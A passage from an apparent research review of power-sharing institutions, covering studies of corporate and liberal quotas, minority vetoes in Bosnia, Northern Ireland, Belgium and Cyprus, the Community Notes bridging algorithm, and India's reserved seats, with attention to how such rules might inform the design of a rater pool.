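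They tried to correct for it with *instrumental variables*, which isolate differences in the rules that come from outside influences. One version used the experience of neighbours, mediators and intervening states. South Africa, for example, promoted power-sharing in Burundi after trying it at home. Another used colonial history and geography to predict corporate rules in former British and French colonies in Africa and Asia. The table gives the coefficients from each test, with "n.s." for those that were not statistically significant.

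| Test | Corporate, elections | Corporate, Polity | Liberal, elections | Liberal, Polity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | −0.339 | −0.089 (n.s.) | 0.985 | 0.818 |
| Outside influence | −1.721 | −0.675 (n.s.) | 1.393 | 1.651 |
| Colonial history | −1.362 (n.s.) | −0.238 (n.s.) | 1.205 | 1.019 |

The effect sizes in the second row are not credible. A coefficient of −1.721 means that going from no corporate rules to the maximum would lower a country's democracy score by more than the full scale. Juon and Bochsler say the outside influences predict the rules only weakly, which makes such estimates unreliable. A check designed for weak predictors still pointed to a positive effect for liberal rules and a negative effect or none for corporate ones.

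Finally, they matched countries that adopted power-sharing with similar countries that didn't. In this comparison, the estimated effect of corporate rules on Polity scores turned positive, though liberal rules still did better. The evidence that liberal rules outperform corporate ones is therefore much stronger than the evidence that corporate rules damage democracy.

The liberal result is also hard to interpret, because a country may adopt liberal rules as part of a wider move to democracy. South Africa wrote its interim constitution while ending apartheid, so its liberal score rose as its elections became freer, and the cabinet threshold was only a small part of the reason they did. The liberal score also combines rules that may work differently. When Juon and Bochsler examined the rules separately, they found signs that sharing executive power could have negative effects under both types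 of power-sharing. Their results are a poor guide to whether a supermajority, a proportional election or a place in cabinet helps most.

### Survival and quality of democracy

Graham, Miller and Strøm (2016), in *Powersharing and Democratic Survival*, asked what keeps existing democracies from breaking down. They used data on 19 institutions in 180 countries from 1975 to 2010 and sorted them by which ones tend to occur together. This produced three kinds of power-sharing:

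- *Inclusive* rules guarantee groups a part in central government, through reserved seats, mandatory coalitions or mutual vetoes.
- *Dispersive* rules give power to regions, as federalism does.
- *Constraining* rules limit what anyone in power can do, for instance through independent courts and protection of religious freedom.

Inclusive rules helped democracies survive after a recent civil conflict but had no systematic effect in other democracies. Dispersive rules made democracies less stable after conflict. Constraining rules helped with or without a recent conflict, although that category includes bans on ethnic parties, which few minorities would see as protection.

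Juon and Bochsler found no extra benefit after a war from corporate rules, which resemble inclusive rules, and liberal rules seemed slightly less effective than in peacetime. The two studies may seem to disagree about the value of inclusive rules after a war because they measured different outcomes. For example, a quota could persuade a former rebel group not to overthrow an elected government without making the next election any fairer.

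Graham and colleagues also combine reserved seats and mutual vetoes into one score for inclusive power-sharing. Their result supports guarantees for groups after a conflict, but it cannot show whether seats or vetoes were responsible. That is a large gap for a developer, who could easily offer seats without a veto.

In a companion study of 70 established democracies from 1990 to 2016, Juon and Bochsler examined the quality of democracy in more detail, using a database of 105 indicators drawn mostly from official statistics and representative surveys. Power-sharing was associated with more ethnic minorities in government, stronger formal rights and more women in parliament, but also with less independent courts and fewer strikes and demonstrations. Ethnic representation was higher mainly under corporate rules, and women's representation was higher mainly under liberal ones.

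The study found no sign that power-sharing made governments less effective, but the relevant data were missing for several Balkan countries, where deadlock is a common complaint. It mostly compared different countries at similar times, and only a handful of them had strong power-sharing. Switzerland and Belgium may have better courts than Bosnia for reasons unrelated to how their groups share power.

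One of its measures compared the government's ideological position with the population's, which is closer to the purpose of an annotator pool. Power-sharing countries did no worse on this measure than others. However, it treated each population as a whole, so a government could score well by matching A's views while ignoring D's.

### The dispute over liberal power-sharing

In *The False Promise of Liberal Consociations* (2026), Matthijs Bogaards argues that scholars have overstated both the advantages of liberal power-sharing and the drawbacks of the corporate type. He also thinks liberal power-sharing is hardly liberal, since power is still shared between groups. He recommends older, more neutral terms, *pre-determination* for the corporate type and *self-determination* for the liberal one.

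Iraq partly supports this argument. It has a liberal score of almost 0.8 for 2005 to 2009 and a corporate score of zero, because its constitution set no ethnic quotas. Yet by unwritten agreement the president is a Kurd, the prime minister a Shia Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Sunni Muslim. In Nigeria, parties long alternated between presidential candidates from the mainly Muslim north and the mainly Christian south. Scoring countries by their written rules therefore credits open institutions with results that bargains between groups helped to produce.

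Nigeria also shows a benefit of flexibility. When a northern president died in office, parties dropped the rotation without having to change the constitution. Competition between multi-ethnic parties grew, and in 2015 the governing party lost a presidential election for the first time. Juon and Bochsler see this as evidence for liberal rules, but acknowledge that elections during this period involved serious fraud and vote-buying.

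The labels "liberal" and "corporate" describe individual rules better than they describe whole countries, and specialists sometimes disagree about which countries belong to which type. McCulloch lists Northern Ireland as liberal, but the review of 373 articles counts it as a hybrid. Burundi scores above 0.9 on both of Juon and Bochsler's scales. *A poisonous cocktail*, a study of ethnic quotas and voting rights, finds that most corporate systems reserve seats for groups but let every voter use the same ballot, which is a liberal feature.

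The review also found good and bad results under both types. Articles on Burundi, Belgium and South Tyrol, an Italian province with a large German-speaking population, mostly reported that corporate rules worked well. Articles on Malaysia, which the review classes as liberal, reported that power-sharing brought stability but also entrenched ethnic divisions. These mixed results support Bogaards's doubts about ranking the two types, but they have the same weakness as the review's overall count and cannot overturn a comparison that follows countries over time.

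Bogaards, Helms and Lijphart (2019) are sceptical of large statistical studies and warn against treating consociationalism and power-sharing as the same thing. Their warning matters when a study tests only part of Lijphart's model, as *The Myth of Consociationalism?* (Selway and Templeman, 2012) does. It examined conflict under 106 regimes in 101 countries, comparing proportional with majoritarian elections, parliamentary with presidential government, and federal with unitary states. The results undercut much of the earlier evidence that proportional elections, parliamentary government and federalism reduce conflict. But many countries without power-sharing have proportional elections or a federal system, and the study did not test ethnic quotas or mutual vetoes.

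### Conflict and grievances

Liberal rules have the better record on democracy, but corporate rules seem to do more to reassure the groups they name. Juon's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Grievances, identity, and political opportunity*, compared the effects of the two types on ethnic groups around the world. Corporate rules reduced grievances among the groups they covered and made them less likely to take part in conflict. Liberal rules led governments to include more groups in practice but had no strong effect on grievances or conflict.

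This may be because a liberal rule guarantees D nothing specific. A low threshold helps only if D's party reaches it, and D may doubt that it will. A reserved seat gives D representation after every election, and D's members can see that the constitution recognizes them. Other groups can also see this recognition, and the dissertation found that corporate guarantees provoked a backlash among groups that didn't receive them.

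*Inclusion, Recognition, and Inter-Group Comparisons* (Juon, 2023) also focuses on comparison between groups, drawing on a large collection of opinion surveys. Juon argues that explicit constitutional recognition does the most to relieve a minority's grievances but also makes people more attentive to what others receive. Juon expects a minority to have more grievances if its guarantees are weaker than those of its peers in the same country or its own kin across a border, however strong they are in absolute terms.

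Suppose B, C and D each had a reserved seat, and the government then gave B and C a veto as well. D would have lost nothing, but on this account its members would feel worse treated than before. Equal guarantees would avoid that comparison among the minorities, but A's members might object to D having the same power with a twentieth of the population.

McCulloch recommends combining corporate and liberal power-sharing. Corporate guarantees would reassure groups that fear for their existence, while liberal rules would protect individual rights and leave room for people who don't organize along ethnic lines. McCulloch judges that power-sharing has done well at ending large-scale violence and including minorities, but less well at making decisions efficiently. The evidence on grievances makes the combination plausible, but the large studies mostly estimate each type's effect separately, so they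 don't test the combination directly.

### Whether naming groups hardens identities

Critics of quotas have long argued that people who vote, apply for jobs and hold office as members of a group will come to think of themselves mainly in those terms. Supporters reply that groups who share power have less to fight about, so their differences should fade. *The long-term consequences of power-sharing for ethnic salience* (Juon, 2025) found evidence for both, using surveys of more than 900,000 people in 132 countries. The study measured ethnic salience, or how much ethnicity matters to people's identity and politics, by how they described themselves and how they intended to vote.

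Sharing power in practice made ethnicity less salient over time. Juon attributes this to narrower inequalities between groups. When a person's ethnicity is less closely tied to their income or access to the state, it becomes a less useful shortcut for deciding whom to trust or vote for. Living for a long time under rules that treat ethnic groups differently had the opposite effect, because the rules kept reminding people which group they belonged to.

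Groups with strong identities may be the ones that demand quotas, so quotas could appear to cause an attachment that existed before them. Some of Juon's models address this by comparing people only with members of their own group surveyed in the same year. These people share a group history, but some have spent more of their lives under the rules than others. The method removes the most obvious objection, though it cannot rule out every other difference between older and younger people.

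The two effects can oppose each other in the same country. A quota that brings an excluded minority into government may weaken ethnic identity by narrowing inequality, but the quota itself strengthens that identity. A government could instead include the minority without naming it in law. This should bring the first effect without the second, but the minority would then depend on that government's goodwill.

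Stronger identities do not necessarily lead to renewed violence. In a dissertation, Juon predicted that corporate rules would reinforce ethnic divisions and bring back conflict in the long term, but found only limited support for this.

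## How vetoes worked in practice

Lijphart expected minorities to use vetoes sparingly, because a group that blocks too often invites retaliation and because just having a veto makes a group feel safer. This held in some places but failed badly in others. In one four-year term, members of Bosnia's parliament stopped 83 laws with one kind of veto and used another kind once. Belgium's language groups have used theirs twice since 1970. The veto rules differed in who could block, what they could block, whether anyone reviewed the reasons, and what happened after a veto.

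| Veto | Who can use it | Scope | Outside review | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, entity voting | Two-thirds of either entity's members in a chamber | All laws | None | The bill fails |
| Bosnia, vital-interest veto | Three of a people's five delegates in the upper house | Anything they say harms a vital interest | Constitutional Court | The court decides if the claim is justified |
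| Northern Ireland, petition of concern (2011–2016) | Any 30 of 108 members | Almost anything | Planned, but never used | The measure needs support from both communities |
| Belgium, alarm bell | Three-quarters of a language group in either house | Most bills, but not budgets | None by a court | A delay of up to 30 days, then parliament decides |
| Cyprus, separate majorities (1960–1963) | Half of either community's voting members | Taxes, elections, municipalities | None | The bill fails |

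### Two vetoes in one parliament

Bosnia's constitution, which was part of the 1995 peace agreement, divides the country into two entities: the Federation, where most Bosniaks and Croats live, and Republika Srpska, where most Serbs live. The lower house has 28 members from the Federation and 14 from Republika Srpska. The upper house, the House of Peoples, has five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs. Both houses must pass every law.

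Entity voting is part of the ordinary count, as Begić explains in *The Dayton Concept of Performing Legislative and Other Functions*. A bill needs a majority that includes at least a third of the members from each entity. If it falls short in either entity, the chamber's three leaders have three days to agree. If they fail, the chamber votes again, and a majority is enough unless two-thirds of either entity's members vote against. Ten members from Republika Srpska can therefore stop a bill in the lower house without giving a reason, as can four of its delegates in the upper house.

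In February 2021, the lower house unanimously passed two laws to speed up the purchase of Covid-19 vaccines. In the House of Peoples, nine delegates voted for them and four from Republika Srpska voted against. A second vote in April had the same result, and the laws failed. Begić, a strong critic of the system, argues that the laws posed no threat to either entity.

The most detailed count for 2006–2010 comes from *Mandatno izvješće o monitoringu rada Parlamentarne skupštine BiH* (2010), by CCI, a Bosnian civic group that monitors parliament. Parliament adopted 170 laws in that term and rejected 130. Of the rejected laws, 83 lacked the required votes from one entity, usually Republika Srpska. The lower house stopped 67 of these and the House of Peoples 16. Entity voting defeated about 28% of the 300 laws that parliament adopted or rejected.

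The pattern also appeared in other terms. Begić reports 156 laws blocked between 1997 and 2007, 136 for lack of consent from Republika Srpska and 20 from the Federation. Another 55 failed between December 2018 and mid-2021. That is roughly 14 a year in the first period and 22 a year in the second, and the later rate is about the same as in 2006–2010.

The rules alone do not explain how much parliament got done. The previous parliament, under the same constitution, had passed 229 laws, 59 more than its successor. Politicians also reached agreement when they badly wanted a result. Five laws that the European Union required for visa-free travel were pending for 14 months, then passed in June 2009 after urgent talks. The counts also leave out proposals that politicians never introduced because they expected a veto.

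### Why delegates rarely use the veto that a court can review

The vital-interest veto belongs to the three peoples, not the two entities. Three of a people's five delegates in the House of Peoples can declare that a proposal would harm one of its vital interests. If a committee cannot settle the dispute within five days, it goes to the Constitutional Court.

Delegates used this veto only four times in 11 years, according to *Of veto players and entity-voting* (2011). The only use in 2006–2010 came from Bosniak delegates, who objected to a non-binding resolution in favour of a Croat public broadcaster. The court ruled that no vital interest was at stake. In *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems* (2017), McCulloch counts nine cases that had reached the courts by 2013, and the judges upheld four of them.

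McCulloch suggests that having to justify a veto may discourage people from using it. Begić reports that Serb delegates had never used the vital-interest veto. A simpler explanation, at least for the Serbs, is that four of their five delegates can block a bill through entity voting, which doesn't involve a court, so they have little reason to risk losing a case.

This does not work as well for Bosniaks and Croats. They share the Federation's ten seats in the House of Peoples, and stopping a bill through entity voting takes seven, so neither group can do it alone. Their restraint is therefore better evidence that review deters people, but they have another way to block that no court reviews. The House of Peoples cannot meet unless at least three delegates from each people attend, so any three from one people can stop its work by staying away. Németh and Hispán (2025) report in *The functioning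 of democratic institutions in Bosnia and Herzegovina* that during their visit to Sarajevo in November 2025, the house had to postpone its session because three Croat delegates were absent.

Review may still discourage weak claims, but the size of this effect can't be measured in Bosnia, because everyone who might use the reviewed veto there has another way to block a measure. A fair test would need a parliament where the reviewed veto was the only way to block a measure.

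Blocking a bill normally leaves the old law in place, but in Bosnia an internationally appointed official, the High Representative, can impose laws. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, called this power a "safety valve". The power keeps the country running, but it may also make blocking less risky for politicians, who can reject a compromise and let an outsider take the blame for the decision. In 2009 the High Representative imposed eight laws, and the prime minister of Republika Srpska threatened to pull Serb representatives out of the national government.

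That conflict grew into a constitutional crisis in 2025, when a court barred Milorad Dodik, by then president of Republika Srpska, from office for defying the High Representative. The tension eased that October, when the entity's parliament repealed several laws that challenged the state's authority. The vetoes were still in place in December, when Németh and Hispán called for reform before the High Representative's office closes. McCulloch notes that Bosnian parties all want to change the veto rules but cannot agree on how.

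### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

Under Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement, any 30 members of the Assembly, whatever their community, could start a veto by signing a petition of concern against a bill, an amendment or a motion. The measure then needed the support of 60% of those voting, including at least 40% of unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and 40% of nationalists, who want a united Ireland.

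Party sizes made the rule much less equal than it looks. After the 2011 election, the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had 38 seats, enough to lodge a petition without help. It also had more than 60% of the unionist members, enough to win the vote that followed. Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, had 29 seats, one fewer than a petition required.

The news site The Detail matched signatures to parties for *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* and found that members lodged 115 petitions between 2011 and 2016. DUP members signed 86, including 82 that no other party signed. Sinn Féin and the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), the other main nationalist party, each signed 29. McCulloch gives a total of 118, perhaps by including three more Sinn Féin petitions that failed to attract enough signatures.

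The use of petitions had grown quickly, from seven before the Assembly's suspension in October 2002 to 33 between 2007 and 2011. In a 2014 briefing in the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Petitions of Concern*, the legal scholar Alex Schwartz said that they had so far mostly blocked divisive motions. Members lodged 60 petitions the following year, largely because of a bill to change welfare benefits. The DUP used petitions against dozens of amendments to the bill, and then Sinn Féin, the SDLP and the Greens used them to stop the bill itself. Welfare affected people in both communities, but the vote split along community lines.

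Petitions also protected politicians from discipline. Between 2012 and 2016, the Assembly's standards commissioner found that five members had broken the rules. Petitions prevented sanctions against three of them, two from the DUP and one from Sinn Féin. In November 2015, same-sex marriage won a majority for the first time, by 53 votes to 52, but a DUP petition blocked it. One DUP member told McCulloch that traditional marriage was a vital interest for most people in both communities.

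McCulloch defends the petition's broad scope. Of the 33 topics that members petitioned about in 2011–2016, about 70% were matters that a narrower veto would also have covered, such as flags, language and Irish-medium schools. Another 12% were equality issues with no clear ethnic side, and McCulloch found the remaining 18% questionable. But the system looks better when counted by topic than by petition. Welfare reform is only one of the 33 topics, but by McCulloch's figures it accounts for 48 of the 118 petitions, so at most 59% of petitions can have concerned vital interests.

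A broad veto is useful because nobody can list every vital interest in advance. Even an infrastructure project, a new road from Derry towards Dublin, became a matter of identity because it linked a largely nationalist area with the Irish capital. But a broad veto also gives parties an incentive to describe more and more issues as vital, which *Vetoes, Deadlock and Deliberative Umpiring* links to a higher risk of deadlock.

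The Assembly still passed 86 laws between 2007 and 2014, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto. That is reasonable evidence against general paralysis, but a count of laws passed doesn't show whether the blocked ones mattered.

### Reform and the move to other vetoes

Under the 1998 agreement, a special committee was supposed to check whether a disputed measure complied with human rights and equality requirements, unless both communities voted to skip this step. But the law that put the agreement into effect provided only that the matter "may" go to the committee, and no petition ever led to such a committee. The Committee on the Administration of Justice, a human rights group, describes this failure in *The Petition of Concern and Stormont's other safeguards and vetoes* (2021).

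In 2015 the DUP and Sinn Féin agreed to use petitions only in exceptional circumstances and to state their reasons. Ten months later they still had not sent the promised protocol to the Assembly's speaker. The cut in the Assembly's size did more to change behaviour. In 2017 it shrank from 108 members to 90, but a petition still needed 30 signatures, and the DUP won only 28 seats. A UK law of 2022 then required signatures from at least two parties, added a 14-day waiting period and ruled out petitions about members' conduct. No party won 30 seats in the 2022 election either.

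CAJ found no petitions in the year after the parties restored the government in January 2020. But ministers have a separate veto, added after a 2006 agreement. Any three can demand a vote that passes only with support from both unionist and nationalist ministers. They used it six times in 2020, as often as in the whole of 2011–2016. The DUP was responsible each time, and the subjects included abortion services and Covid-19 restrictions. CAJ suspects that blocking had moved from petitions to the ministerial veto. The numbers are consistent with this, but they are small, and ministers faced an unusual number of urgent decisions in 2020.

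The earlier uses of this veto matter more for language communities. Between 2011 and 2016, ministers used the veto, which was meant to protect each community, to block proposals for an Irish-language law and for official strategies for both Irish and Ulster-Scots, a variety of Scots associated mainly with unionists. The government had a legal duty to adopt both strategies, and in 2017 the High Court ruled that its failure to adopt one for Irish was unlawful.

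The ruling did not produce a strategy. The first minister and deputy first minister must both agree before an item reaches the government's agenda, which gives each of them another veto. By 2021 the strategies had also stalled at this stage. One minister said the DUP had kept a set of welfare amendments off the agenda 17 times.

The UK Parliament eventually decided several of these disputes. It legalised same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland from January 2020, while the Assembly was suspended, and in 2022 it passed a law creating one commissioner for Irish and another for Ulster-Scots and the Ulster British tradition. Northern Ireland's leaders filled both posts in 2025. As in Bosnia, what happened when a proposal was blocked depended partly on an outside authority, so whether a community gained from blocking depended on what that authority would do.

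### Belgium's alarm bell

Belgium's alarm bell procedure lets a language group that expects to lose a vote delay it. The French and Dutch speakers in each house of the federal parliament form separate groups. Members of one group can sign a motion stating that a bill could seriously damage relations between the communities. Parliament then suspends work on the bill, and the cabinet has 30 days to respond and may propose changes. After that, parliament can pass the bill by an ordinary majority. A group can use the procedure only once on the same bill, and never on a budget or a law that already needs a special majority.

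Szabó (2022), in *Ethnic conciliation in parliaments*, gives the threshold as two-thirds of a language group, but Article 54 of the constitution requires three-quarters, as McCulloch reports. In a group of 60 members, that means 45 signatures rather than 40. A single party would rarely have enough members at either threshold, so rival parties within the language group have to agree that the threat is real.

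French speakers first used the procedure in 1985. They used it again in April 2010, over a plan to split an electoral district around Brussels, which would have prevented many French speakers in the Flemish suburbs from voting for Brussels candidates. The government had already resigned when they used the procedure. Elections followed, and the parties took 541 days to form a new government. They eventually split the district as part of a wider deal that included special arrangements for some of the French speakers affected. Szabó dates the second use to 2007, but French speakers used a different procedure in the same dispute that year.

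Belgians need the alarm bell less than Bosnians need their vetoes, so its two uses in more than half a century may not show the restraint that Lijphart predicted. The constitution requires equal numbers of French- and Dutch-speaking ministers, with the possible exception of the prime minister, and the cabinet decides by consensus. French speakers can therefore stop most government bills before they reach parliament. This was still true after Bart De Wever, a Flemish nationalist, became prime minister in 2025. The communities also run their own schools and cultural policy, so the federal parliament has fewer chances to pass laws that threaten them.

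Belgium's regional and community parliaments can also suspend a bill for talks by declaring a conflict of interest with another parliament. Szabó reports that they have done this more often than members have used the alarm bell. Like the alarm bell, this procedure cannot block a bill permanently. A majority willing to wait can still pass the bill, so a minority gains little from using the procedure routinely.

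### Cyprus, 1960–1963

Cyprus's constitution gave the Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president a final veto over foreign affairs, defence and security. Laws on taxes, elections and municipalities also needed separate majorities among the Greek and Turkish members of parliament. Turkish Cypriots were about 18% of the population and held 15 of the 50 seats, so eight Turkish members could defeat a tax law.

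In 1961, Turkish Cypriot legislators blocked tax legislation, mainly to press the government to carry out two constitutional promises, separate Turkish municipalities and a 30% share of civil service posts. The tax vote was the best leverage they had. The old tax laws expired, and the two sides could not agree on new ones. The same year, the vice-president vetoed a plan for an army with fully mixed units. No proper joint army emerged, and both communities built up armed groups of their own.

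In November 1963, President Makarios proposed 13 constitutional changes, which included abolishing the vetoes and separate majorities. Turkey rejected them, fighting broke out in December, and Turkish Cypriots' participation in the government ended.

Abdel-Fattah (2010), in *The Comparative Effect of Minority Vetoes on Shared Governance*, blames the failure in Cyprus on leaders who did not want to cooperate. McCulloch uses Cyprus as a warning about vetoes that cover too few subjects. The tax dispute offers some support for both explanations. Turkish Cypriots had no veto that could force the government to hire more of them, so they used their veto over tax laws instead. The default made this far more damaging than a blocked bill in Belgium, because rejecting a tax law left the state without an agreed way to raise money.

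### Community Notes, a consent rule in software

Community Notes requires agreement across camps but gives no one a veto. Volunteers write and rate notes on misleading posts, and X publishes the notes whose bridging scores are high enough. These scores exclude approval that comes from a rater and a note being on the same side.

The system finds the camps and the scores together. In the published version of the basic algorithm, it chooses the values that minimize

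$$\sum_{u,n}\Big[(r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2+\lambda_i(i_u^2+i_n^2+\mu^2)+\lambda_f(f_u^2+f_n^2)\Big]$$

where $r_{un}$ is user *u*'s actual rating of note *n* and $\hat r_{un}$ is the predicted one. The prediction is the sum described earlier: a baseline μ, the user's generosity $i_u$, the note's general approval $i_n$, and the product $f_u f_n$ of their positions on a line. The λ terms penalize large values. Because $\lambda_i$ is 0.15 and $\lambda_f$ only 0.03, the system tends to explain a rating by the user's side before it credits the note with general approval. A note normally needs at least five ratings and a general approval of 0.40.

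This rule is less strict than mutual consent. Suppose two camps sit at +1 and −1 on the line and the baseline is 0.2. If we ignore the penalties and differences in generosity, a note's general approval is the midpoint of the two camps' average ratings, minus the baseline. A note that one camp rates 0.9 and the other 0.1 scores 0.3 and stays hidden. If the ratings are 1.0 and 0.3, it scores 0.45 and appears, although most of the second camp may have found it unhelpful. In this simplified form, the rule works like equal representation for two camps, regardless of their size, and strong opposition blocks a note but mild opposition does not. X has since added further checks.

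Only about 11% of notes passed in the analysis by Andreou and Sirivianos, and publication can be slow. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, which studied about 1.7 million notes in 2025, reported that the average wait for publication had fallen from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days.

The delay limits what the notes achieve. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed about 40,000 posts and estimated what would have happened without notes. Reposting was a little over 45% lower after a note appeared, but only a little over a tenth lower across the post's whole life, which implies that about three-quarters of the reposting had happened before the note arrived. Chuai and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, looked at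 all misleading posts, including the many that never received a note, and found no significant drop in engagement. The two results are compatible, because notes can work well on the posts that get them and still come too late, or on too few posts, to change the total.

In July 2025, X began letting AI programs write notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. This can make notes more plentiful and quicker to write, but it does not add raters.

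The need for raters from both camps matters most outside English. The Digital Democracy Institute found that X published 3.6% of Spanish notes in 2023 and 7.1% in early 2025, while the English figure fell from 9.5% to 4.9%, so a large language can evidently catch up. This is harder for smaller languages, and most of those with fewer than 100 notes had none rated helpful. Raters have to be able to read the note, and if nearly all the active raters in a language lean the same way, the system has little evidence that the other side would agree, however accurate the note is.

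## How quotas and reserved seats worked, and whom they left out

India offers the best evidence on whether a guaranteed place in government changes what a group gets from it. Since 1950, the country has reserved seats in its national and state parliaments for the Scheduled Castes (castes once treated as untouchable, about 16% of the population) and the Scheduled Tribes (about 8%). Only members of the relevant group can stand for a reserved seat, but everyone in the constituency can vote.

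These quotas are based on caste and tribe, not language, so they can show what guaranteed places do in general but not whether language communities would use them in the same way. They clearly put people in office who would not otherwise have been there. *Can Mandated Political Representation Increase Policy Influence for Disadvantaged Minorities?* (Pande, 2002) reports that in 1967, members of these castes and tribes held only 12 of the 2,723 unreserved seats in state parliaments. The quotas' effect on voters is less clear.

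### State budgets and government jobs

States with more Scheduled Caste legislators also have more Scheduled Caste voters, so a simple comparison between states would be misleading. Pande separated the effects of legislators and voters by using a delay in the rules. The number of reserved seats depends on the group's share of the population in the census, but it changes only at the first election after new figures arrive. Suppose the Scheduled Castes grow from 15% to 16% of the population in two states, and one holds its next election this year and the other in three years. Between those elections, the states have the same population share but different shares of reserved seats.

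Pande applied this idea to 16 states from 1960 to 1992. In simplified form, the model is

$$O_{st}=\alpha_s+\beta_t+\gamma_1R_{st}+\gamma_2P_{st}+\text{controls}+\varepsilon_{st}$$

where *O* is a policy in state *s* and year *t*, *R* is the share of seats reserved for each group, and *P* is the group's current share of the population. The terms $\alpha_s$ and $\beta_t$ are fixed effects for each state and year. The effect of having more legislators from the group is $\gamma_1$.

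When the Scheduled Castes' share of seats rose by one percentage point, the share of state jobs set aside for the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes rose by about half a point, but spending on welfare programmes for the Scheduled Castes did not change. A one-point rise in the tribes' share of seats raised tribal welfare programmes' share of the budget by roughly a point but did not change job quotas. *From quotas to classrooms* (Owens, Upward and Vinod) gives the corresponding estimates from the published version of Pande's study as 0.6 and 0.8.

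Pande's explanation is that the Scheduled Castes are better educated and more spread out than the Scheduled Tribes, so they gain more from jobs, while the tribes live closer together and gain more from local housing and services. Total spending did not rise, and education's share of the budget fell by slightly less than 0.4 percentage points for each extra percentage point of seats reserved for either group. Some of the gain therefore came out of spending on a service that the groups' own children used.

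In the same study's theoretical model, a quota changes policy only if legislators have some freedom after the election. If parties can hold their candidates to a platform, a legislator's background makes no difference, because any candidate would deliver the same policy. Even when legislators have that freedom, a quota has no effect if the majority in parliament decides everything by itself.

### Constituencies and villages

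Studies that measured outcomes closer to the voters found smaller effects. *Development from Representation?* (Jensenius, 2015) used data on more than 3,100 state constituencies in 1971 and 2001 to match reserved constituencies with unreserved ones that had been similar at the start. After 30 years of quotas, the study found no detectable difference in literacy, employment or village amenities, either for the Scheduled Castes or for everyone else.

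This conflicts with Pande less than it seems to. If Scheduled Caste legislators win a larger job quota for the whole state, people in both reserved and unreserved constituencies can apply for the jobs, so a comparison between constituencies would miss that benefit.

Jensenius also interviewed more than 100 politicians, officials, activists and voters about why legislators did not do more for their own group locally. According to *Caste quotas in politics and development outcomes*, a summary of the research published by Ideas for India, legislators in reserved seats need renomination by their party and votes from outside their group. The Scheduled Castes are a minority almost everywhere, even in the seats reserved for them. In 1932 their leader B. R. Ambedkar wanted them to elect their representatives separately, but Gandhi objected that this would cut them off from other Hindus. Under the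 resulting compromise, representatives from the Scheduled Castes answer mostly to people outside the group.

Owens and colleagues checked the result with a different method. Officials rank the constituencies within each district by their Scheduled Caste population and reserve those at the top. Ropar district in Punjab, for example, had five constituencies and a Scheduled Caste share of 22.6%, so it got one reserved seat. Owens and colleagues compared constituencies just above and just below the cut-off, which should be much alike apart from the quota. They again found no effect on general development, even after adding ten years in which legislators had more money to spend locally.

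Researchers found that reserved seats affected private school enrolment. A national law that took effect in 2010 required private schools to give a quarter of their primary places to poor and minority children, but states enforced it unevenly. Private enrolment was 1.6 percentage points higher in reserved constituencies for all children and 0.8 points higher for Scheduled Caste children. The legislators in these seats were also more often women, so caste may not fully explain the difference. Still, the result suggests that a representative can do more for a group when a law already entitles the group to something.

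Many village councils take turns reserving the president's post for targeted groups. *Ethnic Quotas and Political Mobilization* (Dunning and Nilekani, 2013) compared pairs of similar villages in Karnataka, Rajasthan and Bihar where near-chance decided which one had the quota. According to a summary by Kopas, in *Do Party Politics Undermine Ethnic Quotas?*, people from the targeted groups were 1.6 percentage points more likely to report a job or benefit from the council when the quota applied. The margin of error was about seven points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate gain.

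Party seemed to matter more than caste. Belonging to the president's party may have raised a villager's chance of a job or benefit by as much as 30%. The researchers also read villagers a speech by an invented candidate, varying the candidate's caste and party at random. Villagers were more likely to vote for a candidate from their own party than one from their own caste. This fits Pande's model, in which party discipline can cancel the effect of a quota.

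### A permanent quota for tribes

The quota for tribes is much stronger in the Scheduled Areas, which cover parts of nine Indian states. Members of the Scheduled Tribes hold every council chair and at least half the seats there, and the posts never rotate to other groups. Gulzar, Haas and Pasquale (2020), in *Does Political Affirmative Action Work, and for Whom?*, compared 32,641 villages within ten kilometres of the boundaries of these areas. They studied a national programme that promises every rural household 100 days of minimum-wage work a year and leaves much of the administration to village councils. The table shows how results inside the boundaries differed from those outside in 2012–13.

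| | Scheduled Tribes | Scheduled Castes | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job cards issued | +20.7% | no clear change | −9.8% | no clear change |
| Households given work | +20.3% | no clear change | −8.6% | no clear change |
| Days of work | +24.1% | no clear change | −12.5% | no clear change |

The quota moved work from better-off groups to the tribes without reducing the total amount of work or taking any from the Scheduled Castes. Villages with and without the quota were similar, though not identical, before it began, and the comparison adjusts for the differences that the census recorded.

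Dunning and Nilekani had studied the same work programme and found no clear effect. This may be because the reserved posts rotate, so a president who will probably lose the post at the next election has little reason to build support within the group. Gulzar and colleagues also had a far larger sample and studied a quota that covers half the council as well as the chair. No study has varied these features one at a time, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

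One result counts against Jensenius's explanation. The permanent quota had its largest effect where tribes were a fairly small part of the local population, even though leaders there depended more on votes from outside the tribes. Gulzar and colleagues suggest that tribes in those places had the least bargaining power before the quota and so had the most to gain.

Only a minority of studies found no clear effect. *Representation and development across groups* (Gulzar, Haas and Pasquale, 2018), an earlier draft, includes a table of 14 studies of Indian quotas, three of which concern only women. Eleven reported an effect on the people the quota was for, one found an effect for tribes but not castes, and two found none. The studies measured outcomes ranging from welfare payments to social attitudes, so we can infer little from the count about how large the benefits were.

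### What happened when a seat lost its quota

Supporters often describe quotas as temporary help that a group can give up once voters and parties are used to its candidates. Bhavnani (2016) tested this in *Do the Effects of Temporary Ethnic Group Quotas Persist?*, using the way reserved seats are rounded to whole numbers. Suppose two districts share three reserved seats, and their populations entitle them to 1.45 and 1.55. Each gets one, and the third goes to the district with the larger fraction. A tiny difference in population can therefore decide whether a district keeps a reserved seat when officials redraw the map.

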